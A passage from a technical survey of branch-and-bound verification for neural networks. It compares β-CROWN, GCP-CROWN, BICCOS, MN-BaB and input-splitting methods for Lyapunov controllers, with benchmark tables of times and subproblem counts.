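| De Palma and colleagues | FSB | 309 s; 38,239; 7% | 166 s; 11,214; 4% | 10.5 s; 368; 0% |
| β-CROWN | BaBSR | 226 s; 509,609; 6% | 118 s; 217,691; 3% | 6.1 s; 205; 0% |
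| β-CROWN | FSB | 118 s; 208,018; 3% | 78 s; 116,913; 2% | 5.7 s; 41; 0% |

On the Base network, β-CROWN with FSB explored about 200 times as many branches as BaBSR with linear programs, in a twentieth of the time. Dividing the average time by the average number of branches gives 2.3 seconds per branch for BaBSR and about 0.6 milliseconds for β-CROWN.

The averages depend heavily on the few unsolved properties. If a timeout counts as one hour, the three unsolved properties account for 10,800 of the 11,823 seconds that β-CROWN with FSB spent on the Base network. The other 97 averaged about 10.5 seconds. BaBSR took an average of about 1,675 seconds on the 64 properties it solved, so the difference on solved properties is larger than the factor of 20. The three unfinished runs probably also account for about nine-tenths of β-CROWN's branches, so the figure of 208,018 is a poor estimate of how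 many branches a typical proof needs.

Wang and colleagues measured only the two β-CROWN rows themselves. They took the other figures in this table from each method's authors, and those for two further verifiers from the 2020 competition report. The hardware therefore differs between rows: Wang and colleagues used an RTX 3090, a newer and faster GPU than the GTX 1080 Ti in the *Fast and Complete* experiments or the Titan Xp that De Palma and colleagues used.

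De Palma and colleagues ran BaBSR with linear programs on the same 100 Base properties, solving subproblems in parallel on six processor cores. The average time was 1,352 seconds, the number of subproblems was 7,014, and 25% of the properties timed out. β-CROWN with FSB is about 11 times faster than this version, compared with 20 times faster than the BaBSR run that averaged 2,368 seconds. The properties were selected to be hard for BaBSR, which may also favour the newer methods.

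### Separating hardware, bounds and branching

β-CROWN differs from the original BaBSR in its hardware, its bounds and its choice of ReLU, so the comparison alone can't show which change helped most. *Fast and Complete* separated the effect of processing subproblems in batches from that of optimising the slopes. The experiment used a larger set of properties for the same networks, and every version chose its splits with BaBSR's scores. Properties count as easy if BaBSR had solved them within 800 seconds and as hard if it had needed more than 2,400. The table gives average times:

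| Bounds | Batches | Base, easy | Base, hard | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | no | 522 s | 2,875 s | 3,326 s | 2,855 s |
| Propagation, fixed slopes | yes | 587 s | 3,014 s | 3,457 s | 2,999 s |
| Propagation, optimised slopes | no | 94 s | 1,384 s | 737 s | 287 s |
| Propagation, optimised slopes | yes | 12 s | 634 s | 375 s | 82 s |

Computing loose bounds very fast did not help. Optimising the slopes cut the time by a factor of two to ten, even when the GPU handled only one subproblem at a time, and batching cut it by a further factor of two to eight.

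De Palma and colleagues found the same weakness in fast but loose bounds. They kept BaBSR's choice of splits but replaced the linear programs with the better of CROWN's bound and the quick bound, computed for up to 300 subproblems at once. On the Base network, this version explored a hundred times as many subproblems as the version with linear programs, but the average time rose from 1,352 to 2,418 seconds and timeouts rose from 25% to 66%. Their own iterative solver averaged 809 seconds, with 20% timeouts. They point out that such a solver can start from the parent subproblem's multipliers, whereas a single propagation has to start afresh.

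Wang and colleagues varied the parts of β-CROWN within their own program, so here the code is the same throughout. Each row after the first changes one thing in the full version. The percentages are timeouts:

| Version | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version: GPU, FSB, α and β optimised | 118 s; 3% | 78 s; 2% | 5.7 s; 0% |
| One processor core instead of the GPU | 249 s; 4% | 178 s; 4% | 47 s; 0% |
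| BaBSR instead of FSB | 226 s; 6% | 118 s; 3% | 6.1 s; 0% |
| β not optimised | 164 s; 4% | 149 s; 4% | 8.6 s; 0% |
| α not optimised | 163 s; 4% | 89 s; 2% | 8.4 s; 0% |
| Intermediate bounds not optimised jointly | 140 s; 3% | 91 s; 2% | 5.2 s; 0% |

Even on a single processor core, β-CROWN with FSB took about a tenth of the time quoted for BaBSR on the Base network, so most of its advantage comes from the algorithm rather than the GPU. But the average times include timeouts, which makes the GPU's contribution look smaller than it is. Assuming each timeout again counts as one hour, the solved Base properties took about 110 seconds each on one core and 10.5 on the GPU. On the Deep network, where nothing timed out and both versions made the same 41 branches on average, the GPU was eight times faster. Using 16 cores instead of one lowered the Base average only to 223 seconds.

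Optimising β cut the average time by 28% on the Base network and by almost half on the Wide one. This gain is much smaller than β-CROWN's overall lead over *Fast and Complete*, which took 695 seconds on the Base network with the same branching rule, compared with 226 for β-CROWN. Wang and colleagues say their program is faster than the original *Fast and Complete* even with β switched off, because it optimises more slopes and is better implemented.

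The choice of which ReLU to split mattered about as much as the GPU did for the Base average. FSB roughly halved the time and the timeouts on Base and cut the number of branches by 59%. On the Deep network, it reduced the branches from 205 to 41 but saved only 0.4 seconds, probably because computing the bounds before the first split takes most of the time.

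## Tighter relaxations with fewer subproblems: active sets, multi-neuron constraints and cutting planes

β-CROWN computes bounds very quickly, but with fixed intermediate bounds its result can never exceed that of the triangle relaxation. Several verifiers therefore add constraints that the triangles miss. Their bounds take longer to compute, and they need fewer subproblems in return.

### What a tighter bound has to save

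Suppose a run needs N subproblems, each bound takes c seconds, the hardware processes p subproblems at once, and preparing the extra constraints takes S seconds. The total time is

T = S + N·c/p.

For example, a fast bound with c = 0.1 and p = 1,000 processes 10,000 subproblems per second, so a search with 100,000 subproblems takes 10 seconds. If a tighter bound takes 0.5 seconds per batch and needs so much memory that only 500 subproblems fit on the GPU, the rate falls to 1,000 per second. The tighter bound then makes the search faster only if it leaves fewer than 10,000 subproblems, a tenfold reduction. In a complete binary tree, each level up halves the number of subproblems, so the verifier would have to prune about four levels earlier.

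If the preparation takes 20 seconds, the tighter bound is slower on this problem however many subproblems it eliminates. On a harder problem where the fast bound needs 10 million subproblems and takes 1,000 seconds, a tighter bound that needs a twentieth as many takes 520 seconds, including the preparation.

De Palma and colleagues made two choices in their verifier BaDNB that follow from this calculation. The first, which lowers c, is to compute the intermediate bounds only at the root of the search tree and reuse them in every subproblem. They describe these bounds as a likely bottleneck.

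The second choice varies the tightness of the bound on f itself. BaDNB's solver is iterative, so running it longer gives a tighter bound. BaDNB keeps the runs short while splits still raise the bound a lot, then switches to longer runs once they raise it more than splitting does. For example, if a split raises the bound by 0.02 and a longer run raises it by 0.05, BaDNB uses the longer run, which also avoids doubling the number of subproblems. Together with FSB and a GPU, these choices cut average times by factors of up to 50 compared with earlier verifiers.

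### Active sets: keeping the inputs of a ReLU apart

The triangle describes a ReLU only by its input z and its output h. No convex relaxation in these two variables is tighter, but z is a sum of several quantities, and the triangle does not use their individual values. In the running example, the triangle allows the second ReLU an output of 1 at z = 0, because that point lies halfway between (−2, 0) and (2, 2). At the input (1, 1), z is also 0, but no such averaging is possible because a corner of the box is not halfway between any two other points in the box.

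Constraints on the separate inputs capture this. For ReLU(x1 − x2) on the box, two of them are

h ≤ 1 − x2 and h ≤ 1 + x1.

The chord is the average of these two limits, so it is never below the smaller one. At (1, 1) the first limit is 0, the true output. This limit is the same inequality that raised the bound to 0.25 without a split when used as a cut in a mixed-integer solver.

A ReLU with d inputs has up to 2^d constraints of this kind, one for each choice of which inputs to replace by their limits. With 100 inputs, that is more than 10^30. The active-set verifier therefore uses only a small set of them. It starts from the triangle relaxation, then repeatedly looks for the constraint that its current solution violates most and adds it with its own multiplier.

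Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, collected published results for the Base, Wide and Deep classifiers. These allow a comparison between active sets and an early version of De Palma and colleagues' triangle solver, both with BaBSR's choice of splits. Time per subproblem here means average time divided by average number of subproblems, so it corresponds to c/p:

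| Network | Reduction in subproblems | Increase in time per subproblem | Reduction in total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 16 times | 7.7 times | 2.1 times |
| Wide | 33 times | 11 times | 3.0 times |
| Deep | 5.1 times | 3.6 times | 1.4 times |

The slower bounds thus offset most of the time saved by solving fewer subproblems. On the Deep network, *Fast and Complete* needed about as many subproblems as active sets and little more than half the time.

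### Constraints on several ReLUs at once

A triangle also ignores that different ReLUs share their inputs. In the running example the two triangles allow h1 = 2 and h2 = 1 at (1, 1), a sum of 3. The true sum never exceeds 2. If both ReLUs are active it is 2·x1, if only one is active it is x1 + x2 or x1 − x2, and if neither is, it is 0. Hence

h1 + h2 ≤ 2.

This is a multi-neuron constraint. Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, add such constraints to linear bound propagation in the same way that β-CROWN adds splits, each with a multiplier γ ≥ 0. In the example γ = 0.5 gives

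f ≥ f + 0.5·(h1 + h2 − 2) = 1.25 − 0.5·h1,

and the first ReLU's chord turns this into 0.75 − 0.25·x1 − 0.25·x2, which is at least 0.25 on the box. The constraint proves the property without a split.

Their verifier, MN-BaB, takes its constraints from an earlier incomplete verifier, PRIMA, and optimises γ together with α and β. To prove the same lower bound, it needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer subproblems with the constraints than without them. The effect on the results was much smaller. The table covers the first 100 test images for two residual networks of the same architecture that classify colour photographs, and gives the number of images proved robust and the average time:

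| Version | ResNet6-A, weakly regularised | ResNet6-B, strongly regularised |
|---|---|---|
| No splits, triangles only | 30; 0.4 s | 58; 0.7 s |
| No splits, with constraints | 39; 13.2 s | 61; 4.1 s |
| BaBSR, triangles only | 42; 247 s | 61; 78 s |
| BaBSR, with constraints | 47; 213 s | 63; 66 s |
| MN-BaB's own branching, with constraints | 55; 171 s | 67; 38 s |

These averages understate the gain because runs that time out under every version dominate them. On individual hard properties, the version with triangles and BaBSR took up to 33 times as long as full MN-BaB, while on easy ones the constraints and the new branching made little difference. The constraints also helped more on the weakly regularised network. Ferrari and colleagues explain that such networks have more unstable ReLUs, so each split achieves less.

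MN-BaB's branching accounts for the computation each split requires. It scores a ReLU by the multipliers of the constraints that contain it, then divides the score by the estimated number of arithmetic operations needed to compute the new bounds. After a split, MN-BaB recomputes intermediate bounds only in later layers, so a split near the output takes much less work than one near the input. Dividing by this estimate sped up verification of every property, by around 50% on average.

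MN-BaB's advantage over β-CROWN depended on the network. In tests by Ferrari and colleagues, MN-BaB verified 55 images and β-CROWN 52 on ResNet6-A. On a deeper network the counts were 23 and 18, and on ResNet6-B both tools verified 67. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, MN-BaB did worse than β-CROWN on CNN-A-Mix. It verified 35% of the images in an average of 140 seconds, while the published figures for β-CROWN were 41.5% and 50 seconds.

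#### Constraints for a few neurons only

Multi-neuron constraints for a whole network can take longer to compute than they save. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) generate constraints for only two or three neurons at a time, in up to ten rounds. They choose the neurons using a score adapted from a branching rule, since a ReLU worth splitting probably has a poor relaxation. To find the constant in a constraint such as h1 + h2 ≤ 2, the program bounds the left-hand side for every combination of phases and keeps the weakest bound. The number of inequalities to consider grows from 4 for two neurons to 20 for three and 72 for four.

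They built the method into Marabou, where it replaces only the bound computation before the first split. All later bounds come from DeepPoly, a form of linear bound propagation. On 344 robustness problems for handwritten digits, with a limit of almost four hours, the versions compare as follows:

| First bounds | Problems solved | Average time on solved problems |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 202 | 751 s |
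| Constraints for selected neurons | 301 | 619 s |
| Constraints for nearly all neurons | 94 | 4,622 s |

The gain was largest on a network with eight layers of 100 neurons, where the number of solved problems rose from 33 to 98 of 100. On most networks, easy problems took longer than with DeepPoly. Selecting few neurons was not always best. On a network with multiplication and softmax units, the verifier solved all 36 problems with constraints for nearly all neurons, but 29 with constraints for fewer. The networks had at most 800 hidden neurons and the machines had two processor cores, so the experiment shows little about verifiers that run on a GPU.

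### Cutting planes from a mixed-integer solver

Mixed-integer solvers generate cuts that can combine inputs, outputs and phase variables from any layers. Zhang and colleagues noticed that such a solver, given tight intermediate bounds, could prove with almost no branching some properties on which faster verifiers timed out. Their method, GCP-CROWN, makes these cuts usable in bound propagation.

Each cut gets a multiplier, as a split does in β-CROWN. The phase variables need an extra step because ordinary bound propagation doesn't include them. Without cuts, the best value of the phase variable *a* in the big-M encoding gives the chord as the ReLU's upper bound. A cut that includes *a* can change this value, and therefore the slope of the upper bound.

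The solver CPLEX, with branching switched off, generates the cuts on the CPU while the GPU runs branch and bound. GCP-CROWN adds new cuts as they arrive. The cuts hold in every subproblem because CPLEX derives them for the original problem. If no cuts arrive, GCP-CROWN is the same as β-CROWN.

GCP-CROWN was the first verifier to settle all 300 properties of the Base, Wide and Deep classifiers, in less than five seconds each on average. On the Base network it needed 2,581 subproblems, 81 times fewer than β-CROWN. Each subproblem took 2.8 times as long, so the average time fell by a factor of 29, from 118 to 4.1 seconds. Three timeouts account for most of β-CROWN's 118 seconds, so the gain on a typical property is much smaller. On the Deep network the number of subproblems rose from 41 to 111, but the time still fell from 5.7 to 3.9 seconds.

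GCP-CROWN proved 23 of 30 harder properties from the 2021 competition for the same classifiers, while the version of α,β-CROWN that had won the competition proved 11. At most 27 could be proved, because an attack had refuted three. Zhang and colleagues examined the cuts for the 39 hardest subtasks, each of which compares the correct class with one wrong class. CPLEX supplied an average of 1,683 cuts per subtask. Before any split, the cuts raised the average lower bound by 0.51, from −2.54, and proved only four subtasks. A modest gain at the root can still avoid many subproblems, because the cuts apply to every subproblem. Every cut contained a phase variable, and more than 99% combined several layers, so a method limited to single-layer constraints would have missed nearly all of them.

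### Cuts from subproblems already proved

On large image classifiers, with 5 to 30 million parameters, CPLEX failed to solve even the first linear program within 200 seconds and produced no cuts. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025) obtains cuts from the search itself. Its method, BICCOS, turns every proved subproblem into an inequality on phase variables.

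In the running example, suppose the verifier splits the first ReLU and then, in the active branch, the second. The subproblem with the first active and the second inactive has a lower bound of 0.25, so it contains no counterexample. Let a1 and a2 be 1 for an active ReLU and 0 for an inactive one. The sum a1 + (1 − a2) counts how many of the two splits an input agrees with. It is 2 in the proved subproblem and at most 1 for every other combination of phases. Any counterexample must therefore satisfy

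a1 + (1 − a2) ≤ 1, or a1 ≤ a2.

The cut excludes one of the four combinations of phases. It also excludes many fractional points, including a1 = 1 and a2 = ½, where the original relaxation reached −0.25. Adding the cut to the undivided problem raises the relaxed minimum to 0, which is attained at the input (1, 0) with a1 = a2 = ¾.

The cut also removes real inputs, such as (0.5, 1). The new minimum is therefore a valid lower bound on f only for the inputs that the search has not yet verified, which is enough for a proof.

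#### Why the cut needs strengthening

This cut does not help within the same search tree, because every other subproblem differs from the proved one in at least one split, so it has a1 = 0 or a2 = 1 and already satisfies the cut. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten the cut by removing some of the splits and computing the bound again. In the example, making the second ReLU inactive is enough for a bound of 0.25, whether or not the first is active. The shorter cut is a2 ≥ 1, which means the second ReLU is active at any counterexample. This cut helps wherever the verifier has not yet split that ReLU. On the undivided problem, it raises the bound to 0.25 and completes the proof.

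Of the half of the splits that raised the bound least, BICCOS drops only those without a positive multiplier, because the bound currently depends on the others. It can also build several shallow search trees before the main search, since a cut from one tree is valid and often useful in the others. SMT-based solvers related to Marabou learn similar facts from contradictions and use them to reject combinations of phases. A cut can also raise the bound of a subproblem before the verifier has split any of the ReLUs in the cut.

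#### Results with and without CPLEX

Zhou and colleagues reran β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN on their own machine. Each benchmark has 200 problems, and each cell gives the share proved, the average time and the average number of subproblems on problems that needed branching. The last column adds the shallow trees, CPLEX's cuts or both, depending on the network:

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS, basic | BICCOS, automatic |
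|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A-Adv | 45.5%; 5.2 s; 63,810 | 48.5%; 4.8 s; 28,559 | 47.5%; 4.9 s; 18,614 | 49.0%; 4.3 s; 9,903 |
| CNN-A-Mix-4 | 51.0%; 0.8 s; 1,566 | 54.5%; 3.8 s; 18,271 | 55.0%; 7.0 s; 26,609 | 56.0%; 5.2 s; 10,060 |
| CNN-B-Adv | 47.5%; 6.4 s; 18,106 | 49.0%; 10.1 s; 17,310 | 52.0%; 8.2 s; 9,804 | 54.5%; 17.8 s; 12,783 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5%; 15.5 s; 1,886 | 59.5%; 19.3 s; 1,884 | 62.5%; 12.7 s; 1,465 | 62.5%; 13.6 s; 1,216 |
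| TinyImageNet | 67.5%; 28.9 s; 907 | 67.0%; 31.6 s; 809 | 70.0%; 13.9 s; 903 | 70.0%; 16.3 s; 874 |

On the two large benchmarks at the bottom, GCP-CROWN waited for cuts but received none. It took about three to four seconds longer than β-CROWN and proved one fewer problem on TinyImageNet. BICCOS proved five or six more problems than β-CROWN on each benchmark. On TinyImageNet, its basic version took half as long as β-CROWN but needed almost exactly as many subproblems, so a smaller search tree cannot explain the speedup.

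CNN-A-Mix-4 is the clearest case in which cuts increased the number of subproblems. Part of the increase may come from averaging over harder problems, because basic BICCOS proved eight problems that β-CROWN did not. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the cuts may be less effective on this network.

On small networks, inferred cuts do not replace CPLEX's cuts. On 30 competition properties from 2022, β-CROWN proved 20, basic BICCOS 22 and GCP-CROWN 25, while the automatic version of BICCOS, which uses both kinds of cut, proved 26. The shallow trees did not consistently help, and on CIFAR-100 they lowered the share proved from 62.5% to 61.5%. The trees take 2 to 10 seconds, and strengthening the cuts takes another 3 to 20 seconds on hard problems, so under a short time limit the cuts may come too late to help.

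### Network size and hardware

On very small networks, the tightest method can prove the most properties, but it may not be the fastest. Ferrari and colleagues compared their tool, MN-BaB, with ERAN, which combines PRIMA's constraints with a mixed-integer program. On a small classifier of handwritten digits, ERAN verified 732 of 1,000 images, which were all the images that an attack had failed to refute, and took 38 seconds per image. MN-BaB took 21 seconds per image but verified 710, and the published figure for β-CROWN was 716. On the deeper residual network, where the mixed-integer program is too large, ERAN verified 11 of 100 images and MN-BaB verified 23.

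Faster hardware shifts the balance in the other direction. A GPU that handles more subproblems at once increases p for bound propagation but does not speed up CPLEX, so the preparation time S takes up a larger share of the run. Results on the CNN-A-Mix classifier suggest this effect. In the 2022 comparison, GCP-CROWN averaged 29 seconds on an RTX 3090, against an older published time of 50 seconds for β-CROWN. When Zhou and colleagues reran both on an H100, a much faster GPU, GCP-CROWN took 9.7 seconds and β-CROWN 4.8. Changes in software and time limits may account for some of this reversal. GCP-CROWN still verified more images on the H100, 47.5% against 42.5%, so the cuts remained worthwhile for hard problems even though they no longer saved time on average.

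## Neural controllers: input splitting with millions of subproblems

The strongest verifiers split ReLUs for image classifiers, but usually split the input for neural controllers. A controller takes the state of a physical system as input, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, and outputs a control, such as a motor torque. The verification problem combines the controller with a model of the system. The state typically has between two and twelve variables, so there are few dimensions to split. The property must hold over a large region of states, where a single split can narrow the ranges of many neurons.

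The model usually also contains functions that are not piecewise linear, such as sines and products. Fixing every ReLU phase leaves these functions in place, so the remaining problem is not a linear program, and ReLU splitting alone cannot guarantee an answer. Cutting the box tightens their relaxations too. For a product xy with lower limits l_x and l_y, linear bound propagation can use the plane

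xy ≥ l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y.

Its error is (x − l_x)(y − l_y), which is at most the product of the widths of the two ranges. Halving both ranges therefore cuts the largest error to a quarter.

### A Lyapunov condition as a verification problem

To prove that a controller brings a system to a target state x*, engineers look for a Lyapunov function V. This is a quantity that is 0 at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls along every trajectory. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, train the controller and V together. One of their forms for V is

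V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(x*)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)(x − x*)‖₁,

where φ is a neural network, R a learned matrix, ε a small positive number, and ‖·‖₁ the sum of absolute values. This V is 0 at the target and positive elsewhere by construction, so only the decrease needs a proof.

Let g(x) be the state one time step after x, with the controller in charge. A motor with limited torque cannot recover from every state, so the proof covers only a region S, the states in a box B with V(x) below some level ρ. The condition to verify for every x in B is

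V(x) ≥ ρ, or [V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) and g(x) is in B].

With κ = 0.1, V must fall by at least 10% per step. If x is in S, the condition ensures that g(x) is in S too. The same holds at every later step, so V shrinks towards 0 and the state approaches the target. As a margin function, the condition reads

f(x) = max( V(x) − ρ, min( (1 − κ)·V(x) − V(g(x)), d(g(x)) ) ) ≥ 0,

where d is the distance to the nearest face of B, negative outside it.

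The clause V(x) ≥ ρ is there because α,β-CROWN works on boxes, while S usually has a curved boundary. Earlier methods proved the decrease on all of B and then took the largest level set of V that fits inside. Yang and colleagues compare the two approaches on a system with g(x) = 0.9x, V(x) = x1² + x2² and B = [−1, 1]². The earlier approach certifies a disc of area 3.14, and the new condition certifies the whole square, with area 4. For a quadrotor, the earlier condition was impossible to satisfy, because attacks always found violations somewhere in the box during training. Yang and colleagues find the largest valid ρ by bisection, which requires several verification runs.

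### Why boxes shrink near the target

At the target, V(x) and V(g(x)) are both 0, so the decrease has no margin there. A version of the same example with one variable shows the effect on the number of boxes. With V(x) = x² and κ = 0.1, the verifier must prove that

0.9·x² − 0.81·x² ≥ 0.

On a box from a to b, with 0 < a < b, interval arithmetic gives the lower bound 0.9·a² − 0.81·b², which is positive only if b is less than 1.054·a. Linear bounds use the tangent at the midpoint below the first term and the chord above the second. They give the lower bound 0.09·a² − 0.225·(b − a)², which is positive for b up to 1.63·a. Covering the range from 0.01 to 1 takes 88 boxes with interval arithmetic and 10 with linear bounds. With either method, the width of a box must shrink in proportion to its distance from the target.

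A box that contains the target cannot get a positive bound. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* therefore allows a small tolerance, such as 10⁻⁶, in the decrease. With this tolerance, a box extending 0.0011 to either side of 0 passes in the example. The guarantee is slightly weaker, since V settles at or below 10⁻⁵ (the tolerance divided by κ) but may not reach 0.

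Yang and colleagues changed the branching rule to favour cuts through the target. This helps especially when V has a kink there, as in the formula above. For V(x) = |x|, a cut at 0 makes V linear on each half, so the bound is exact.

### Thousands of boxes at a time

α,β-CROWN keeps the open boxes on a stack. In each round it takes a batch off the stack, bounds f on all of them at once on the GPU, discards those it has proved, cuts each of the others in two and puts the halves back. According to the tutorial, a batch can contain tens of thousands of boxes. Each half is again a box, so these splits need no multipliers like those of β-CROWN.

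The tutorial recommends using the sensitivity rule to choose which dimension to split, rather than cutting the longest edge, but notes that this does not always improve the result. The rule multiplies the width of the box in each dimension by that dimension's coefficient in the linear lower bound. ReluVal uses the largest possible slope instead of this coefficient.

The rule can fail in the two-variable version of the example, as it does for the decrease on the box −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, 0.5 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.6. For x1, both the tangent at 0 and the chord are flat, so the coefficient is 0, yet x1 lowers the bound by 0.81. The rule scores x1 at 0 and x2 at about 0.01, so it cuts x2. Further cuts of x2 do not change the score of x1, so a verifier that followed the rule strictly would never cut the variable that causes the error. A score like ReluVal's would be 6.84 for x1 and 0.03 for x2, so it would cut x1.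 Cutting the longest edge or cutting through the target also avoids this failure.

### Run times on learned controllers

Yang and colleagues report the following verification times for controllers they trained themselves:

| System | Variables | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 33 s |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 39 s |
| Pendulum, controller sees only the angle | 4 | 94 s |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 1.1 hours |
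| Quadrotor, controller sees only lidar distances | 8 | 8.9 hours |

When the controller sees only measurements, a second network estimates the state, and the errors of this estimate count as additional variables.

They also compared α,β-CROWN with an older verifier based on mixed-integer programming, using controllers trained with the older verifier's method. For a four-variable system in which a cart balances a pole, α,β-CROWN took 129 seconds and the older verifier took 448. For a six-variable model aircraft, α,β-CROWN took 217 seconds and the older verifier took 1,935. On the pendulum, α,β-CROWN was slower, taking 11.3 seconds against 7.8, because starting the program took most of its time.

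The time depends on more than the number of variables. The quadrotor took 18 times as long as the model aircraft, although both have six variables. Part of the difference may be because Yang and colleagues checked only part of the box for the aircraft. They left out the parts that the older implementation had missed, to keep the comparison fair.

### Clip-and-Verify: reusing a bound that failed

A linear lower bound that is too weak to verify a whole box usually still verifies part of it. If f ≥ a·x + c on the box, then f is positive wherever a·x + c is positive, so only the inputs with a·x + c ≤ 0 still need to be checked. Plain input splitting discards this information. Clip-and-Verify (Zhou and colleagues) uses the inequality as a constraint on the remaining inputs.

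On the running example, this step leads to the same calculation as Planet's from the condition f ≤ 0, except that a box encloses the remaining inputs. The box runs from ⅔ to 1 in x1 and from 0 to 1 in x2, a twelfth of the original area. The new bound is again 0.125, which completes the proof after two bound computations, compared with five when cutting the box without this step.

Zhou and colleagues found it better to cut the box first and then shrink each half with the parent's constraint. For example, the constraint x1 + x2 ≥ 0 cannot shrink the box [−1, 1]², because the region that satisfies it touches all four sides. After a cut at x1 = 0, the constraint requires x2 ≥ 0 in the left part, which halves that part.

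The full method, complete clipping, also tightens the bounds of unstable neurons, using the same search over multipliers as for ReLU splits. On a hard ACAS Xu problem, this took 0.0028 seconds per round on a GPU. The linear-programming solver Gurobi took 2.47 seconds for similar accuracy, even when limited to ten iterations.

#### Fewer boxes, but not much less time

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on three competition benchmarks. Each cell gives the total time and the total number of subproblems for the problems proved:

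| Version | Lyapunov controllers | ACAS Xu | NN4Sys |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 115 s; 142.3 million | 281 s; 7.2 million | 1,581 s; 4.4 million |
| Shrink the box | 99 s; 92.4 million | 151 s; 3.1 million | 1,194 s; 2.7 million |
| Cut first, then shrink | 98 s; 66.4 million | 150 s; 2.6 million | 1,166 s; 2.3 million |
| Complete clipping | 84 s; 5.3 million | 169 s; 1.5 million | 2,846 s; 2.1 million |

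On the 40 Lyapunov problems, complete clipping removed 96% of the boxes but reduced the time by only 27%. One reason is that these problems already took only about 2.9 seconds each, and some of that time does not depend on the number of boxes. On easy ACAS Xu problems, every version took about one second, whether it needed 12,600 boxes or 6,400. If the Lyapunov problems have a similar fixed time, it accounts for about 40 seconds of both totals. The remaining time would then have fallen from 75 seconds to 44, so each box would have taken about 16 times as long, because the verifier now also tightens neuron bounds.

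Batching may limit the gain further. A GPU often takes nearly as long to process a half-empty batch as a full one, and the verifier can bound the two halves of a box only after it has bounded the box itself. A deep search therefore takes many rounds even if each round contains few boxes. On NN4Sys, complete clipping took 80% longer than no clipping because the extra work outweighed the savings.

Harder problems benefit more. One ACAS Xu problem timed out without clipping, while complete clipping proved it in 6.9 seconds with about 530,000 boxes. Zhou and colleagues also tried two problems for a quadrotor with six state variables, with a limit of three days each:

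| Version | Quadrotor | Quadrotor, larger region |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | over 72 hours | over 72 hours |
| Shrink the box | 58 hours; 2.63 billion | over 72 hours |
| Complete clipping | 22 hours; 1.11 billion | 29 hours; 1.47 billion |

The start-up time is negligible in these runs. On the first problem, complete clipping reduced the number of boxes by 58% and the time by 62% compared with shrinking alone. The proofs cover only a thin layer of states, with V between 0.2 and 0.20001 on the first problem and between 2.0 and 2.1 on the second, so they do not by themselves show that V decreases throughout the region.

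### Closed loops over many steps

A Lyapunov condition concerns a single step, but other properties concern a whole run, for instance that a vehicle reaches its goal within 50 steps and never enters an unsafe area. Akinwande and colleagues link copies of the controller and the system model, one for each step, into a single graph. Their program CLIPPER, which is unrelated to Clip-and-Verify, can split on the initial state, the state at any later step, or a neuron of the controller. It might, for example, split the speed at step 15 into values above and below 1, then recompute the ranges for all following steps in each part.

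CLIPPER scores all these splits by the gradient of the bound with respect to the quantity to be split. On 12 benchmark problems, it never chose to split a neuron. In a unicycle model whose controller has 500 ReLUs, only seven were unstable in the first pass. Akinwande and colleagues explain that most of the relaxation error comes from the system's dynamics. The experiment did not include a run with forced neuron splits, so it does not test whether avoiding them was the better choice.

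With the same number of subproblems, also splitting later states made the final set of reachable states 1.4 times smaller on the unicycle and 1.7 times smaller on a rotating rigid body than input splitting alone. The runs took 25% and 15% longer, respectively.

CLIPPER proved six of the eight true properties in the suite and computed reachable sets for the four false ones. Its times again depend on more than the number of state variables:

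| System | State variables | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.2 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 79 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard controller | 4 | 865 s |
| Rotating rigid body | 6 | 3.5 s |
| Airplane | 12 | 14.6 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | no result |

The airplane has 12 state variables, but six of them start at exactly 0, so the initial box has only six dimensions to split. The unicycle and the robot turn as they move, and CLIPPER describes each reachable set with an axis-aligned box, which fits a rotated set poorly. CORA, which can describe sets more flexibly, needed only 13 seconds for the unicycle and 265 seconds for the robot.

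### Few inputs, but a large network

Input splitting can struggle even with few inputs if the network causes most of the error. The TwinStream networks were an artificial case, where a single ReLU split could replace many boxes. Akinwande and colleagues give a more realistic one, an emergency braking system that uses camera images. The state consists only of distance and speed, but the graph also contains a convolutional controller and a network that generates the camera image. Earlier work had divided the states into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 undecided. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these, some by calculating braking distance without using the network. Akinwande and colleagues expect the remaining 2,752 to need splits on the controller's neurons as well as on the inputs, but they have not yet shown that this works.

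The braking system has only two state variables, but its image generator has four further inputs that can change at every step, so a graph of 20 steps has 82 inputs in total. Random disturbances also add inputs in other systems. The number of inputs can therefore grow with the length of the run, even when the state is small.

### Growth with the number of state variables

The quadrotor proof used 1.11 billion boxes, about as many as an even grid with 32 divisions for each of the six variables. The same grid in 12 variables would have about 10^18 boxes. Checking them at the speed of that run, roughly 14,000 boxes per second, would take nearly three million years. An adaptive search needs fewer boxes than an even grid, but Yang and colleagues still name the number of dimensions as the main obstacle to larger systems.

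Tighter bounds can reduce the number of divisions per variable. The box count for ReluVal assumed an error proportional to the width s of a sub-box, but for smooth functions the error can be proportional to s². With a margin of 0.01 and a region of width 2, an error of s² instead of s lowers the number of divisions per variable from about 200 to 20. With six variables, the total falls from 6.4·10^13 boxes to 6.4·10^7.

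*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) pursues this idea with bounds on the network's second and third derivatives. Combining these bounds with branch and bound on a GPU made verification substantially faster than with methods that use no derivatives or run on CPUs. Verification time still grows exponentially with the number of variables, and the paper describes verifying very high-dimensional systems as an open problem. It suggests reducing the dimension or exploiting loose connections between a system's parts.

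## The order of search, pruning and early stopping: Oliva, ABONN and NeuralSAT

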